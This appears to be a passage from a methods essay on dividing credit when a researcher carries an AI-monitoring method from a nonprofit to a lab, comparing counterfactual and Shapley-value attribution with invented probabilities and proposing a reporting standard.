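Suppose the investigator is convinced that Ines brought the method to the lab, and that the lab's engineers had also read the nonprofit's paper. The investigator must then decide how to divide the credit between Ines and the paper. The table gives made-up probabilities that the lab would have had a working monitor within a year.

| What reached the lab | Chance of a monitor within a year |
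|---|---|
| Neither the paper nor Ines | 0.10 |
| The paper only | 0.30 |
| Ines only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Together, the paper and Ines raised the chance by 0.80. The usual way to measure a contribution is to remove it and see what is lost. Without the paper, the chance falls from 0.90 to 0.40, so the paper gets 0.50. Without Ines, it falls from 0.90 to 0.30, so she gets 0.60. These add up to 1.10, which is more than 0.80 because the paper and Ines each make the other more useful, and this method counts that benefit twice.

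Removing contributions can also give too little credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either one is removed, the other still invents it, so each gets no credit and nobody seems responsible for calculus.

The Shapley value avoids both problems. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The calculation averages what each contribution adds across every order in which the contributions could arrive. The paper adds 0.20 if it arrives first and 0.50 if second. Ines adds 0.30 if she arrives first and 0.60 if second.

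paper's credit = (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35

Ines's credit = (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45

These add up to 0.80, as they should. If the investigator is only 84% sure that Ines carried the method, her expected credit falls to about 0.38.

The order in the calculation is imaginary and unrelated to the dates on the timeline. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists the conditions that Shapley started from, and only one formula satisfies them all. The shares must add up to the total, and swapping the players' names must not change the share each role receives. If the players take part in two projects, each player's share in the combined project must equal the sum of that player's shares in the two.

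The same rule applies to the earlier example, in which the paper alone saved the lab three months, Ines alone saved six and a half, and the two together saved seven. The paper gets the average of the 3 months it saved alone and the 0.5 it added to what Ines saved, which is 1.75 months. Ines gets the average of 6.5 and 4, which is 5.25. Removing each in turn would have credited them with only 4.5 of the seven months, because either one alone would have saved much of the same time.

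A funder deciding what to do next may need a different number. Sempere describes a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, and each could instead produce 10 units alone. If both are still deciding, each looks responsible for all 15 units, so they may choose the joint project and miss the 20 they could produce separately. The Shapley value credits each of them with 7.5 units, which is less than the 10 each could produce alone, so it favors the separate projects.

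But if Bob has already paid for the joint project, Alice adds 15 by joining him and only 10 by going elsewhere, so she should join. Derek Parfit criticised judging people's choices by their share of a total, and *Shapley values ii* (Sempere, 2020) considers how his arguments apply to Shapley values. One solution is for Alice to treat Bob's payment as fixed. Similarly, if the lab has already committed to hiring Ines, a funder who can still pay for the nonprofit's paper should expect the paper to add 0.50, not 0.35.

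Sempere also outlines an impossibility theorem, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting systems. It implies that every rule for dividing value has some unwelcome feature. For a study of past events, the Shapley value is a reasonable choice because its shares add up to the total. But an investigator should also report the 0.50 and 0.60, because readers need them to judge what would have happened otherwise.

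### Replacement hires

So far, the calculation has assumed that without Ines the lab would have hired nobody who knew the method. More likely, it would have offered the job to someone else. Suppose that person would have brought the same method half the time. Without Ines, the lab's chance of having a monitor is then an average of 0.90 and 0.30:

chance without Ines = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

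Ines's counterfactual contribution falls from 0.60 to 0.30, although she did the same work. If the replacement would have been as likely to know the method without the paper as with it, her Shapley value also halves, from 0.45 to 0.225. The paper's Shapley value rises from 0.35 to 0.425, because the paper would have helped the replacement too.

The best evidence of whom the lab would have hired instead is its shortlist. If two of the four other finalists had built similar monitors, a half is a fair guess for the chance that the lab would have hired one of those two. Labs are unlikely to share a shortlist, but a manager might say whether the second choice worked in the same area.

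The other option is to count the rejected candidates as contributors. Sempere considers a job that produces 100 units of value and has several equally good applicants with nothing else to do. With two applicants, the Shapley value is 66.7 units for the organisation and 16.7 for each applicant. With three, it is 75 for the organisation and 8.3 for each applicant. Strangely, each rejected applicant gets as much credit as the one who does the job. This may be a sensible way to value a pool of talent, but a study of who brought a method to a lab should use the replacement only to estimate what would have happened without the hire.

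### The group that trained the mover

Ines learned to build monitors at the nonprofit, which paid her salary and had staff who helped her. If she could not have brought the method without that training, the nonprofit contributed the training as well as the paper. An investigator could count the training as a third contribution or combine it with the paper, and the choice changes everyone's share.

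| How the investigator divides the contributions | Nonprofit's credit | Ines's credit |
|---|---|---|
| The paper, and Ines with her training | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| The paper, the training, and Ines | 0.55 (0.30 for the paper and 0.25 for the training) | 0.25 |
| The nonprofit as a whole, and Ines | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The lab and the monitor are the same in each row. Sempere found the same problem in an example of a charity that reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but for about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. A nonprofit could therefore make its record look better by choosing how to count the contributors.

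The nonprofit should share the credit for the hire if she learned this method there. Crediting earlier influences makes less sense. Her university taught her to program and a fellowship may have introduced her to the field, but on that basis they would share the credit for everything she ever does. An investigator can mention them without assigning them a numerical share.

A short list is also more practical. With ten contributors, the investigator would have to estimate the lab's chance of success for 1,024 combinations, almost all of which never existed. No one can make sensible estimates for more than about three or four contributors.

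### What the former group lost

A lab's gain from hiring Ines may be partly the nonprofit's loss. Suppose the nonprofit had been helping a second lab build a monitor, and her departure cut that lab's chance of having one within a year from 0.40 to 0.25. The move raised the first lab's chance by 0.30, allowing for her likely replacement, so the net gain is 0.15, half of what a study of the first lab alone would find.

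The nonprofit may get something back through reverse flow, for example if Ines persuades the lab to give her old colleagues access to its models. The investigator should weigh any such gain against the loss.

Grant proposals are good evidence of what a nonprofit lost when a researcher left for a lab, if it wrote them before it knew that she was leaving. They set out what the nonprofit expected to do with her, and the investigator can compare this with what it did. Whatever she would have invented next is the hardest loss to estimate, but it would be wrong to count it as zero just because it is unknown. A funder who ignored losses altogether would have to rate a nonprofit more highly the more of its staff left for the labs.

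### Objections

An obvious complaint is that the numbers are made up. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, criticised work on Bayesian process tracing for giving too little practical guidance and too little attention to the method's pitfalls. Fairfield and Charman accept that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. In an appendix, they reworked a study of a Chilean tax reform, using six pieces of evidence to compare one explanation with three rivals. They then varied the starting probabilities and the strength of the evidence to see whether the conclusion held.

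The same check on Ines's monitor gives these results.

| Prior | Detail unpublished | Detail in public code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Someone who at first thought it unlikely that Ines carried the method would still think it more likely than not after an unpublished detail matched. A reader who dislikes all three priors can apply the ratio of 12 to 1 to a different one. In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, the political scientist Andrew Bennett quotes a colleague's view that Bayesian analysis exposes judgements researchers had to make anyway. This is a good answer to the complaint about priors, but it doesn't help much with the credit calculation. The chances of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40 used there describe things that never happened, so evidence about the lab's code can't improve them.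 Comparison teams can help, but the investigator should give the credit results as ranges.

Hindsight is harder to correct. Once a monitor works, people remember the idea as obvious, and the lab's engineers may honestly believe they were about to build one. This raises the estimate of what the lab would have done anyway. People at the nonprofit, who also know that the monitor worked, can easily remember Ines's departure as the moment when everything changed. The best protection is documents written before the outcome was known, especially the lab's research plans from the months before she arrived. If those plans never mention monitors, the engineers' confidence deserves less weight.

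Investigators can fool themselves in the same way, by adjusting their explanation whenever a fact doesn't fit. TASO warns against such "just so" stories and advises that the more researchers change a hypothesis, the more they need new evidence to test it. If Ines arrived too late, the investigator may reasonably suggest that she phoned the lab earlier, but should then look for a record of the call.

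Privacy is a serious objection because the list of possible carriers includes people's friends and partners. The investigator should record only contact that concerned the work, let people correct what the study says about them, and avoid asking for anything covered by a confidentiality agreement. The published version can use roles instead of names, but this offers little protection in such a small field, where "a researcher who left a 20-person nonprofit for a lab's monitoring team in March" identifies someone as well as a name would. If a finding could expose somebody to a lawsuit, it is better to publish only totals across several cases, even though outsiders could not then check them.

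Finally, the cases people choose to study are usually successes. A nonprofit will suggest that investigators look at Ines, and not at the colleague whose method the lab ignored. Investigators can avoid this bias by choosing which moves to study before knowing how they turned out, for example by studying everyone who left the nonprofit in a two-year period. If nine people left and two carried a method that the lab used, the rate is 22%, whereas a study of only those two would suggest a rate of 100%. Tracing each of a lab's current methods back to its source instead shows a funder how much of the lab's safety work came from people it hired. That approach misses methods that a recruit brought and the lab then abandoned, such as Turner's attempt to improve Gemini by steering.

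### A minimum reporting standard

Readers can check a study's conclusion only if they know what the investigator looked for and did not find. The table lists what every study should report, with invented examples of entries that would be enough for Ines's monitor.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| How the investigator chose the case | One of nine departures in two years, all studied |
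| The method | A small model, trained on real and staged logs, that flags sabotage |
| Dates | Ines joined in March; the lab first used the method between May and July |
| Possible carriers | Seven people, of whom five gave interviews |
| Rival routes | Paper, call or visit, independent invention; no public code found |
| Matching details | Both real details matched; none of ten decoys did |
| Comparison teams | One of three had a monitor within a year |
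| Strength of evidence | 12 to 1 for the first detail, less for the second; results for priors of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 |
| Credit | Results from removing each contribution and from the Shapley value, with the list of contributors |
| Replacement and loss | The second choice worked in the same area; a project with another lab slowed down |
| Restrictions | The lab removed two paragraphs before publication |

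In many studies, investigators will have to write "unknown" in several rows, most likely those for comparison teams and replacements. These two rows matter a great deal for assigning credit, but not for establishing whether the method moved. An investigator who knows nothing about either can still report that Ines probably brought the monitor to the lab, but should not put a number on how much difference it made.
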